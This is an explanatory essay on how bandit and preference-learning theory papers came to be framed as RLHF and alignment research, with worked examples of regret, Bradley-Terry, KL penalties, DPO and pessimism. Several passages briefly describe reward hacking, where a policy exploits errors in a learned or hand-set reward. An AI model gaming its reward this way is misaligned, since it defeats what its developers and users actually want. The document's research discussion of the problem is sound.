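# How learning theory papers came to present themselves as work on AI alignment

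## Learning from comparisons, RLHF and the meanings of "alignment"

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learning method needs, and what it can guarantee. One of its problems is how to find the best option from many comparisons in which a person picks one of two. Companies that build chatbots now collect the same sort of data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind of answer those people prefer. Developers often call this "aligning" the model. After 2022, many theoretical papers on bandits, ranking and optimization began to introduce their problems as questions about RLHF and alignment, although much of the mathematics is older than either term.

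### What the papers contain and where they appear

Most learning theory papers have the same structure. They define a model, a simplified description of who chooses what and what they get to observe, and add assumptions that narrow the situations it can describe. Then they prove a bound, an inequality that limits, for example, how many mistakes a method makes or how many examples it needs. The bound holds whenever the assumptions do, so no experiment is needed to check it. If the assumptions fail, the method may still work well, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

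Two conferences specialize in learning theory, the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) and Algorithmic Learning Theory (ALT). COLT's organizers name theory as the primary focus in their *Call for Papers* for 2027 and ask for complete proofs, while experiments are optional. ALT's *Call for papers* for 2026 has a similar scope. Theorists also publish at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, in the theory areas of the large machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), and in statistics and optimization journals. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), a paper on learning from comparisons, cites work from a range of venues, including a 2009 ICML paper, a 2017 survey in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, and papers from NeurIPS in 2023 and ICLR in 2025.

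### Bandits, comparisons and regret

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats the choice of a lead article for each visitor to Yahoo's front page as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner sees a context, picks one action and receives feedback on that action only. The site has some information about the visitor, such as her age or what she has read before. It shows her one article, and she clicks or she doesn't. Nobody finds out whether she would have clicked on a different one. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with different payoffs.

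If the site always shows the article with the best record so far, it may never discover a better one. If it keeps experimenting, it wastes visits on poor articles. Regret puts a number on how well it copes: the total reward a learner loses by not having acted optimally from the start. Over $T$ visitors,

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\Big],$$

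where $a_t$ is the article the site shows to visitor $t$, $a_t^*$ is the article with the highest expected reward for her, and the reward $r$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If perfect choices would have earned 100 clicks on average and the site's own choices earn 80, its regret is 20.

A typical bound assumes that an article's chance of a click is a linear function of some known features of the visitor and the article. Under that assumption, there are algorithms whose regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of visitors. Four times as many visitors means only twice the regret, so the average loss per visitor shrinks toward zero. Without the linearity assumption, there is a tradeoff between computation and regret. Of two more general algorithms that Li and colleagues discuss, one keeps the $\sqrt{T}$ rate but may need an amount of computation exponential in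 the number of features. The other is fast, but its regret can grow like $T^{2/3}$. For a million visitors, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rate gives regret of order 1,000 and the second gives regret of order 10,000.

If the site instead shows two headlines side by side and asks the visitor which she would rather read, the problem becomes a dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two actions and learns only which one won. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes the model as a table that holds, for each pair of options, the probability that one beats the other. Regret needs a new definition because there are no clicks to count. The common definition takes the probability that the best headline would beat each of the two shown, subtracts one half from each, and averages the results. If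 the best headline beats A 60% of the time and B 70% of the time, a round that pits A against B has a regret of (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. Regret is zero when the site pits the best headline against itself, but the site learns nothing from that round. Some theorists instead bound sample complexity, the number of comparisons a learner makes before it stops and names the best option with a chosen level of confidence.

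There may be no best headline, because visitors as a group can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) covers the case where the better option depends on the visitor. It handles these cycles with a "von Neumann winner", a randomized rule for choosing headlines that wins at least half the time against any other rule.

Single choices also miss effects that build up over time. The site might ask a reader to compare two whole weeks of front pages, where Monday's articles affect what she wants to read on Tuesday. Reinforcement learning deals with such sequences of decisions, normally by trial and error with a numerical reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces the numbers with comparisons between behaviours. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, present it as a way around the difficulty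 of designing a good reward by hand. It is harder to analyse than a bandit, because a comparison of whole weeks does not show which day's articles made one week better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, date the field's first papers to 2011. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved what was, to their knowledge, the field's first regret guarantee.

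### How RLHF trains a language model

By then, theory was well behind practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had trained large neural networks to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing them the score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Most tasks needed at most a few hours of this work, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had an obvious formula. The researchers also cited concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems" as a reason for their interest, and thought that better ways of communicating human goals would help. They had thus linked comparison data to alignment five years before theorists took up the connection in large numbers.

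OpenAI applied the method to general instruction-following in March 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) called the resulting models InstructGPT. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

The training has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model to imitate those answers. Next, contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt (between four and nine at a time for InstructGPT). The developer uses these rankings to fit a reward model, which is a function that scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

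To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

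Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Chess ratings also turn score differences into probabilities of winning, and the Plackett–Luce model extends the idea from pairs to rankings of several items. The developer chooses the reward model that makes the contractors' choices most probable by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress that comparisons can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level.

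With a reward model in hand, the developer could simply train for the highest score. But the reward model is an estimate, and it is reliable only for answers like those that people compared. A policy (the rule that turns prompts into answers, here the language model itself) can drift toward answers that exploit its errors. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

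Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Theorists like this objective because it has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for $r$ and put the result back into the objective, which becomes, for each prompt, $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it costs nothing exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

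Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, and B scores one point more. With $\beta = 1$, the share of B rises to about 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it rises to about 65%. An answer that the reference policy never gives stays at zero, however well it would score. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the objective for the main InstructGPT models had an additional term that rewarded them for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well.

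Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, who put the same expression for $r$ into the Bradley–Terry model, where $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, the average of

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

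so the developer can fit the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage.

A chatbot looks much like the news site, with the prompt in place of the visitor and the answer in place of the article. Ouyang and colleagues themselves call their reinforcement learning set-up a "bandit environment", because it presents a prompt, takes one answer, returns a reward and ends. Liu and colleagues report that many RLHF methods treat the problem as a contextual bandit. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course present the choice between chatbot responses as an application of dueling bandits.

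The match has limits, because a dueling-bandit learner chooses each new pair based on earlier results, while training from human preferences typically uses a fixed batch of comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. OpenAI could collect new comparisons as its model improved, but most of the InstructGPT data came from models that had only learned to imitate. A learner that cannot gather new comparisons depends on coverage, which means how well the collected data represent the outputs that a good policy would produce. Another worry is misspecification, where the assumed model of rewards or preferences cannot represent the real one. The headline cycle is an example, because Bradley–Terry scores would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible.

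Kaufmann and colleagues trace the term RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022, which at first used it to mean the same thing as preference-based reinforcement learning. Many researchers now cite the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues as the origin of RLHF, though it used the older term. A theorist who switches from one term to the other may therefore still be studying the same problem.

### Three things people mean by "alignment"

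Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly some 40 contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, and not to "any broader notion of 'human values'". The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

Other researchers use "alignment" differently. In *Position*, an ICML paper, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three meanings and argue that work toward one can set back another. Task reliability means that a system does what its developer or user asks. Social judiciousness means that it avoids harming society, which it can fail to do even when it works as its developer intended. Takeover avoidance means that it does not pursue goals that lead to loss of human control. They place InstructGPT under task reliability. That seems right for its main measurements, which were contractors' ratings, although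 OpenAI's stated criteria (helpful, honest and harmless) also partly cover social judiciousness.

The phrase "AI alignment" was first used for work on avoiding AI takeover. According to Jha and colleagues, it first spread around 2016 in work on advanced AI systems that did not yet exist, and other academic and industry researchers adopted it over the next few years. By 2022 it could also describe making a language model follow instructions. The InstructGPT team conceded that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems, but added that RLHF was a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems. A theorist who calls a result about RLHF a result on alignment could therefore mean that it bears on making current models follow instructions or on aligning superhuman systems.

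### What a framing is

A paper's framing is the motivation and application that its authors claim for the formal result. The framing can change while the result stays the same, because a theorem about comparisons holds for anything that satisfies its assumptions, whether headlines, chess players or chatbot answers.

Some papers had a gap between their framing and their theorems long before chatbots. Li and colleagues began with the problem that a news site's stock of articles keeps changing, but the regret bound they gave for their own algorithm assumes a fixed set of articles. There is nothing wrong with that, because they stated the assumption and supported the framing with an experiment. On a Yahoo dataset of over 33 million events, their algorithm got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored context.

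Authors who prove a dueling-bandit theorem with linear scores and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ might connect it to language models in several ways. They might write that it bears on which pairs of answers a developer should send to raters, provided the scores are close to linear, which is accurate. They might write only that RLHF motivates the problem. This is looser, because the feedback is of the same kind but a developer who trains on a fixed batch never makes the choices the theorem is about. If they write that the algorithm aligns language models with human values, they overstate the result, because the theorem measures regret against hidden scores and leaves open whether those scores capture anybody's values. Authors can easily slide from the modest claim to the large one without meaning to mislead. The Stanford slides go in a few lines from an algorithm that learns which response a user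 prefers to responses that "align with user values". This shorthand is harmless enough in a classroom, but a reader who wants to know what the mathematics guarantees has to translate it back into the narrower claim.

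## How papers introduced the same problems before and after 2022

### Search engines, taste tests and robots

The dueling bandit problem began as a problem about search engines. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) describes a company that installs an intranet search system for a new customer. The system has several built-in ways of ranking documents, and nobody knows in advance which will work best on this customer's files. Employees would struggle to give each page of results a meaningful score, but the system can mix the results of two ranking methods into one list and record which method's results get the clicks. The paper also gives the taste of food and the attractiveness of products as examples of things that people can compare more easily than they can score. A companion paper, *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling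 Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009), is also about search, both on the web and on a user's own desktop.

Clicks of this kind are called implicit feedback, because people reveal a preference while doing something else. When a developer pays contractors to compare a chatbot's answers, the contractors give explicit feedback.

The search engine influenced the mathematics as well as the introduction. Theorists had long studied how to find the largest item in a set by means of unreliable comparisons, and Yue and colleagues present their problem as a new version of that one. The earlier papers they cite charge the same price for every comparison. On a live search engine, a comparison between two bad ranking methods does more harm than one between two good ones, because somebody has to use the results. So the new definition of regret charges each comparison according to how many users would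 have preferred the best method to the ones they saw. The most efficient older algorithms do badly by this standard, since they spend too many comparisons on options far from the top. The new algorithm's expected regret is of order

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\,\log T,$$

where $K$ is the number of ranking methods, $T$ is the number of comparisons, and $\varepsilon$ is the best method's probability of beating the runner-up, minus one half. With ten methods, a best one that beats the second best 60% of the time, and a million comparisons, this gives regret of order 1,400, ignoring constants.

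The formula doesn't refer to search, so a theorist could replace the ranking methods with chatbot answers and keep every step of the proof. The answers would need a fixed order from best to worst, and the winning probabilities would have to satisfy two further conditions. Yue and colleagues give two examples of models that meet these conditions, including the Bradley–Terry model, which developers now use to fit reward models. The regret would mean something different, however, because an employee loses time when search results are poor, while a paid rater loses nothing by reading two poor answers and the developer may learn something useful from her choice.

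Papers on preference-based reinforcement learning gave other motives. Novoseller and colleagues noted that research on the subject was increasing, but that it was still hard to formulate the problem in a way that could be analysed. A year later, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, started from the difficulty of writing down a good reward. Rewards that designers set by hand can lead to reward hacking, where a system does well on the reward as written but behaves in ways the designers did not want. They argued that comparisons are often easier to specify and help to avoid such behaviour. They mentioned robot teaching, game playing and clinical trials as applications, and their broader impact statement added others, including drone control, tutoring systems and social decision making.

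The introduction and impact statement of the 2020 paper don't use the word "alignment" or mention language models. But the paper addresses a problem that also concerns AI safety researchers. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, on reward hacking, and it cites the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues as an example of robot teaching. So in 2020, theorists could draw on the safety literature without presenting their paper as a contribution to it.

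Papers from before 2022 could also overstate what they had tested. According to one paper's abstract, experiments show that the method is effective "when it is applied to real-world problems". But the experiments use a four-by-four grid and randomly generated problems with 20 states, and a formula generates the comparisons. The main text accurately calls the environments synthetic. Such mismatches predate the fashion for RLHF, which might otherwise be blamed for them in a 2024 paper about language models.

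### Introductions from 2023 on

Several later introductions start with language models. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) opens by describing RLHF as an essential part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its initial training on text, and presents the theory as a response to RLHF's "tremendous empirical success". *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) begins with the observation that preference feedback can help "align models with human intention". *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) lists language processing before robots and recommender systems in its applications.

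Papers after 2022 kept much of the earlier reasoning. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the learner receives comparisons because annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to score one. Yue and colleagues had made this argument about search results and food. Zhan and colleagues warn that a hand-made reward can produce undesirable behaviour when it "does not align with human intention", and their example is a robot arm that learns to play table tennis. The 2020 paper made the same argument without the verb "align". Xu and colleagues had also treated human judgement as expensive, counting comparisons separately from other steps because people have to supply them. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* likewise has a separate goal of low query complexity, which is the number of questions a learner asks people.

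The word "align" is new here, but in these passages it only means making a system behave as people want, which is closest to task reliability. None of the passages mentions loss of human control.

A more substantial difference is that theory now follows practice. Yue and colleagues proposed a problem and suggested where it might arise, whereas theorists who write about RLHF try to explain a technique that companies already use. That technique has features the earlier papers did not consider, such as the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model close to the reference policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* treats this penalty as one of the two characteristics that separate RLHF from ordinary reinforcement learning.

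With the penalty, the best policy still gives some probability to every answer the reference policy might produce, whereas in an ordinary bandit it picks only the best option. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $\beta = 1$. The exact solution from the previous section then multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)}$, which is at least 1, and divides it by $Z(x)$, which is at most $e$, so every answer keeps at least about 37% of its reference probability. A learner that applies this formula to its current estimates will therefore still try each of the reference policy's answers from time to time, as long as the estimates also stay between 0 and 1. This makes it more plausible that a greedy method, which never experiments on purpose, can do well.

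Practice also influenced the algorithm in *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?* Earlier algorithms needed new human comparisons each time the policy changed. Zhan and colleagues object that people would have to wait while the system gathers new behaviour, and they point out that OpenAI collected most of its InstructGPT comparisons independently of the later training steps. Their algorithm therefore gathers all the pairs of behaviours first. People label the whole set, and the algorithm then fits a reward and optimizes the policy. The guarantee still requires rewards that are linear in known features, but RLHF gave the theorists a reason to change the formal problem, as the search engine had for Yue and colleagues.

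### Where in a paper the framing appears

Other papers present their theorems before connecting them to RLHF. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) study a contextual dueling bandit in which a neural network estimates the hidden scores. The abstract mentions online recommendation and the ranking of web search results, and the introduction lists fine-tuning language models alongside rating restaurants and movies. They discuss RLHF properly only after the theorems, in a section on further implications, where they call it the most widely used method for aligning large language models.

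There they make two claims. One is that their algorithm could improve the data for RLHF. A language model would generate many answers to a prompt, and the algorithm would pick two for a person to compare. This is close to what they prove, because their algorithm chooses pairs and learns from each result before it chooses the next. In the ethics statement they describe their contributions as primarily theoretical and the use in RLHF as a potential one, and in the conclusion they leave language model alignment to future work.

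The other claim, that one of their theorems guarantees the quality of the reward model in RLHF, is more of a stretch. The theorem bounds the error in the estimated difference between two options' scores, but only for a sufficiently wide network. Part of the bound is an error term that, for a network of fixed depth, grows like

$$\frac{t^{4/3}}{m^{1/6}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms and setting a tuning parameter to 1, as in their experiments. Here $t$ is the number of comparisons so far and $m$ is the width of the network. The hidden scores lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and an error term much larger than that tells us nothing. To get it down to 1, the width has to reach about $t^8$. After 1,000 comparisons, that is $10^{24}$ units per layer.

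The networks in the experiments have two hidden layers of 50 units. Width conditions like this are common in the theory of neural bandits, and a method can work well where its guarantee does not apply. On two artificial nonlinear score functions, the neural algorithms had lower regret than algorithms that assume linear scores. But a developer cannot use the theorem to find out how accurate a real reward model is.

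*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* opens with the alignment framing, but its formal problem stays close to the older literature. For one class of sequential problems with a linear structure, it offers the first algorithm that runs efficiently and has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The result would be just as interesting to someone working on robot teaching. The paper presents alignment as a reason to care about preference feedback in general, and its description of the result mentions no property of language models.

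In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2024) make RLHF part of the definition of the problem. They study a contextual bandit with a KL penalty, the training objective from the previous section. In another version of the abstract, they argue that popular ways of training on a fixed batch, including DPO, do not explore enough. They describe their work as a study of "the alignment process of generative models".

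That description sounds more ambitious than anything in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, but it matches the mathematics more closely, because developers do try to maximize this objective. The phrase "the alignment process" is fair if it means this kind of training. A theorem about the objective can show how much data a method needs to get near the maximum, but not that the maximum is what people would want. A paper's emphasis on its connection to alignment is therefore a poor guide to how well that connection holds.

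### The change of name

In 2023, some researchers still treated RLHF and preference-based reinforcement learning as two names for the same thing. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduced its subject as "also known as RL from human feedback". In *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, Zhan and colleagues combined the names as "preference-based reinforcement learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)" and referred readers to the 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues for an overview of the older field.

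The new name also came to cover older work. Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, which has RLHF in its title, cites both a 2018 paper called *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and a 2023 paper called *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A student who learns the subject from the survey will think of both as RLHF. The name probably became the common one mainly because of the success of InstructGPT and ChatGPT, since far more people heard of the method through chatbots than through robots or Atari games.

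Some theorists still use the older name, preference-based reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2025) uses it in the title and in the first sentence of the abstract. Others have begun to give RLHF and the older name different meanings. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (AISTATS 2026), Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues present them as rival approaches. They call RLHF a powerful way of aligning generative models, but object that it relies on a learned reward model, which may be misspecified and open to reward hacking. They describe preference-based reinforcement learning as "a more robust alternative" because it uses preference comparisons directly.

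The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because RLHF also starts from comparisons, and Agnihotri and colleagues' own algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward models. This can keep a learner from relying too much on one bad estimate, but it helps little if no candidate can represent what people prefer. They have a better reason for using the sequential version of the problem. Their example is a conversation of several turns, and a bandit with one prompt and one answer leaves out how an early reply affects the rest of the conversation. They prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, and test an approximate version of the algorithm in simulations and on image generation.

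Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) went back to the older name for one of their papers. They posted it in May 2023 as *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, and ICML listed it under that title the same year. A version dated October 3 is titled *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. ICLR made the paper a spotlight poster in 2024 under the new title.

Hardly anything else in the abstract changed. In the first sentence, "offline reinforcement learning with human feedback" became "offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (PbRL) with human feedback", and the rest is the same word for word. The abstract still includes the algorithm, the guarantee that it can compete with any policy whose behaviour the data cover, and the stated lower bounds. Zhan and colleagues also kept the algorithm's name, FREEHAND, which they formed from letters in the old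 wording. They kept language models as an application too. The October introduction's list of applications has nine citations for language models, three for games and two for robots.

The companion paper on how to query people changed more. It appeared at an ICML workshop in 2023 as *How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, with an abstract that began by defining RLHF. At ICLR in 2024 it became *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024), and the abstract used the same wording to define preference-based reinforcement learning instead. Both versions mention practical success in fine-tuning language models, but they describe different gaps in earlier research. According to the workshop abstract, existing *empirical* work had failed to address how to choose which pairs of behaviours to show people. According to the ICLR abstract,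 existing *theoretical* work concentrated on regret and failed to capture most of the practical frameworks. The authors also narrowed their claim to need less human feedback, replacing "the existing literature" with "the existing theoretical literature" as the point of comparison. The later wording is more accurate because they had shown an improvement on earlier bounds.

*Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) originally had the subtitle "A Provable KL-constrained Framework for RLHF". Xiong and colleagues later changed the title and added two authors. The new subtitle, "Bridging Theory and Practice for RLHF under KL-Constraint", still mentions RLHF but moves the emphasis from proof toward the link with practice.

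None of these changes has a documented motive. Reviewers may have asked for them, or the authors may have wanted to reach different readers or use a more exact name. Xiong and colleagues, who kept "RLHF", include the KL penalty in their formal problem, while the two papers that switched to "preference-based" leave it out of their objectives. Both of those papers deal with general sequences of states and actions, as the preference-based literature had done for years. If RLHF means roughly what developers do to language models, the older name suits these two papers better. But three papers are not enough to establish a pattern, and two of them share some authors.

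### What a count could add

Examples like these show that the framing exists and what forms it takes, but not how common it is. There seems to be no published count, by venue and year, of learning theory papers that introduce their problems through RLHF or alignment. Even a raw count would be hard to interpret.

The first difficulty in counting papers is that conferences grow. If a conference accepts 200 papers one year, 10 of which mention RLHF, and 600 a few years later, 30 of which mention it, the number has tripled but the share is still 5%. A rising share would be more informative, but it could have two causes. Some theorists may describe an old problem in new terms. Others may have worked on something unrelated before ChatGPT and then moved to problems about human feedback because these had become important. A keyword search would count both groups, though only the first has changed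 its framing while keeping its topic.

Keywords are also ambiguous. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, "misalignment" means a mismatch between the behaviours that a system asks people about and those that its current policy produces, and has nothing to do with human values. If people compare clips of things the system no longer does, their answers help it little, so the paper proposes asking about recent behaviour. A search for "alignment" and related words would find this paper but miss one that discusses the same training problems under the heading of reward hacking. The subtitle of *Neural Dueling Bandits*, "Preference-Based Optimization with Human Feedback", sounds like RLHF, but the abstract is about recommendation and search.

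A paper's title can differ between records. The computer science bibliography dblp still lists the 2023 preprint by Xiong and colleagues under its first title. Going by title, the paper on offline reinforcement learning by Zhan and colleagues would count as "human feedback" in a list from ICML 2023 and as "preference-based" in a list from ICLR 2024, although its abstract reports the same results in both versions.

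Similarly, a theory paper that cites the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues has not necessarily joined the literature on language models. Xu and colleagues cited it in 2020 for robot teaching. In 2023, Zhan and colleagues cited it for robot learning in one paper and for games in the other, and in both they gave separate references for language models. Somebody therefore has to read the sentence around a citation to find out what it is for. To test for a change in framing, they would have to do this for the first public version of each paper, across complete lists of accepted papers from before and after 2022, and count how often RLHF appears in the problem definition, in the opening motivation or only in a remark near the end.

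## What bandit theorems prove about training from human feedback

Since 2023, bandit theorists have proved results about how good a model a developer can train with the comparisons she has paid for, and which comparisons she should pay for next. Some of these results depend on how companies train language models, while others hold for any problem in which people compare things.

### Learning from a fixed batch

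*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) opens with the problem of aligning machine learning systems with human values and offers an analysis that "justifies the empirical success of RLHF in InstructGPT and ChatGPT". The paper studies a contextual bandit with a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ known numbers, or features, describing a prompt and an answer, and $\theta^*$ is an unknown list of weights. A developer could take the features from the last hidden layer of a pretrained model and fit only the weights, but in practice the features usually change during training as well. The paper assumes that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

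Maximum likelihood, which developers use to fit reward models, does well in this setting. Let $g_i$ be the true difference in score between the two answers in comparison $i$, and $\hat g_i$ the estimated difference. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i - g_i)^2} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and twice as many features need about twice as many comparisons.

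But the left-hand side is an average over the pairs that people compared, and a developer also wants to use the reward model on other answers. Suppose that answer A beats B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and that C beats B in 2 of 2. The estimate puts A ahead of B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points. C's lead over B has no finite estimate, because a larger lead always makes two wins out of two more probable. Zhu and colleagues cap the size of the weights, which keeps the estimate finite but still leaves C in front. A greedy rule goes by the estimates alone, so it picks C. Yet C could easily be worse than B, since an answer that beats B only 22% of the time still wins twice in a row about one time in 20.

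A more cautious rule scores each answer by its lower confidence bound, the lowest value plausible given the data. At 95% confidence, A beats B at least 57% of the time, a lead of 0.30 points. C might beat B only 22% of the time, a deficit of 1.24 points, so the rule picks A. Theorists call this approach pessimism, and Zhu and colleagues apply it to linear rewards with many features.

More data does not always make the greedy rule reliable. In their counterexample, four answers have true scores of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the $n$ comparisons are between the first and second answers, and the last is between the second and third. The second answer is the worst of the four, but it beats the third about 27% of the time. When it does, the greedy rule picks the first or second answer and loses at least one point. Further comparisons of the first two answers don't help, so the expected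 loss stays above 0.1 for every $n$.

On the same data, the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though the fourth answer, which is the best, never appears in a comparison. The rule can find it because of the linear features. The fourth answer differs from the third in exactly the way the first differs from the second, and the data contain plenty of comparisons of the first two.

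The general guarantee for the pessimistic rule multiplies the estimation error by a coverage factor, which depends on how well the data represent the best policy. In the example with A, B and C, this factor is about 1 if A is the best answer and about 22 if C is. The guarantee is therefore much weaker if C is best, and in that case the cautious developer does miss it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

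OpenAI used a KL penalty to train InstructGPT and did not compute lower confidence bounds. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy close to answers like those in the data, and that their analysis provides a rationale for it. This interpretation is sensible, but they don't prove it. The two methods can disagree because the penalty depends on how rare an answer is under the reference policy, while a lower confidence bound depends on how much can be learned about the answer from people's comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B 49.9% of the time each and C 0.2% of the time, and the developer caps C's estimated lead over B at 4 points. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives C about 8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives C almost every time.

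The theorem gives a good reason to distrust a reward model on unfamiliar answers, but it falls short of justifying the success of ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their policy picks the highest-scoring answer, whereas developers fine-tune an existing model, and that no theory yet covers that whole procedure. Their bound for nonlinear rewards also contains a term that does not shrink as the developer collects more comparisons.

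### Rankings, comparisons and rewards

OpenAI split the InstructGPT contractors' rankings into pairs, which gives 36 pairs for a ranking of nine answers, and fitted the reward model as if each pair were a separate comparison. The pairs are not really independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has to rank A above C. The Plackett–Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain:

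$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}},$$

where $r_k$ is the score of the answer in position $k$. If three answers have equal scores, each of the six possible rankings has probability 1/6. Multiplying the probabilities of the three pairs gives each ranking only 1/8, and the remaining quarter goes to cycles, which nobody can express in a ranking.

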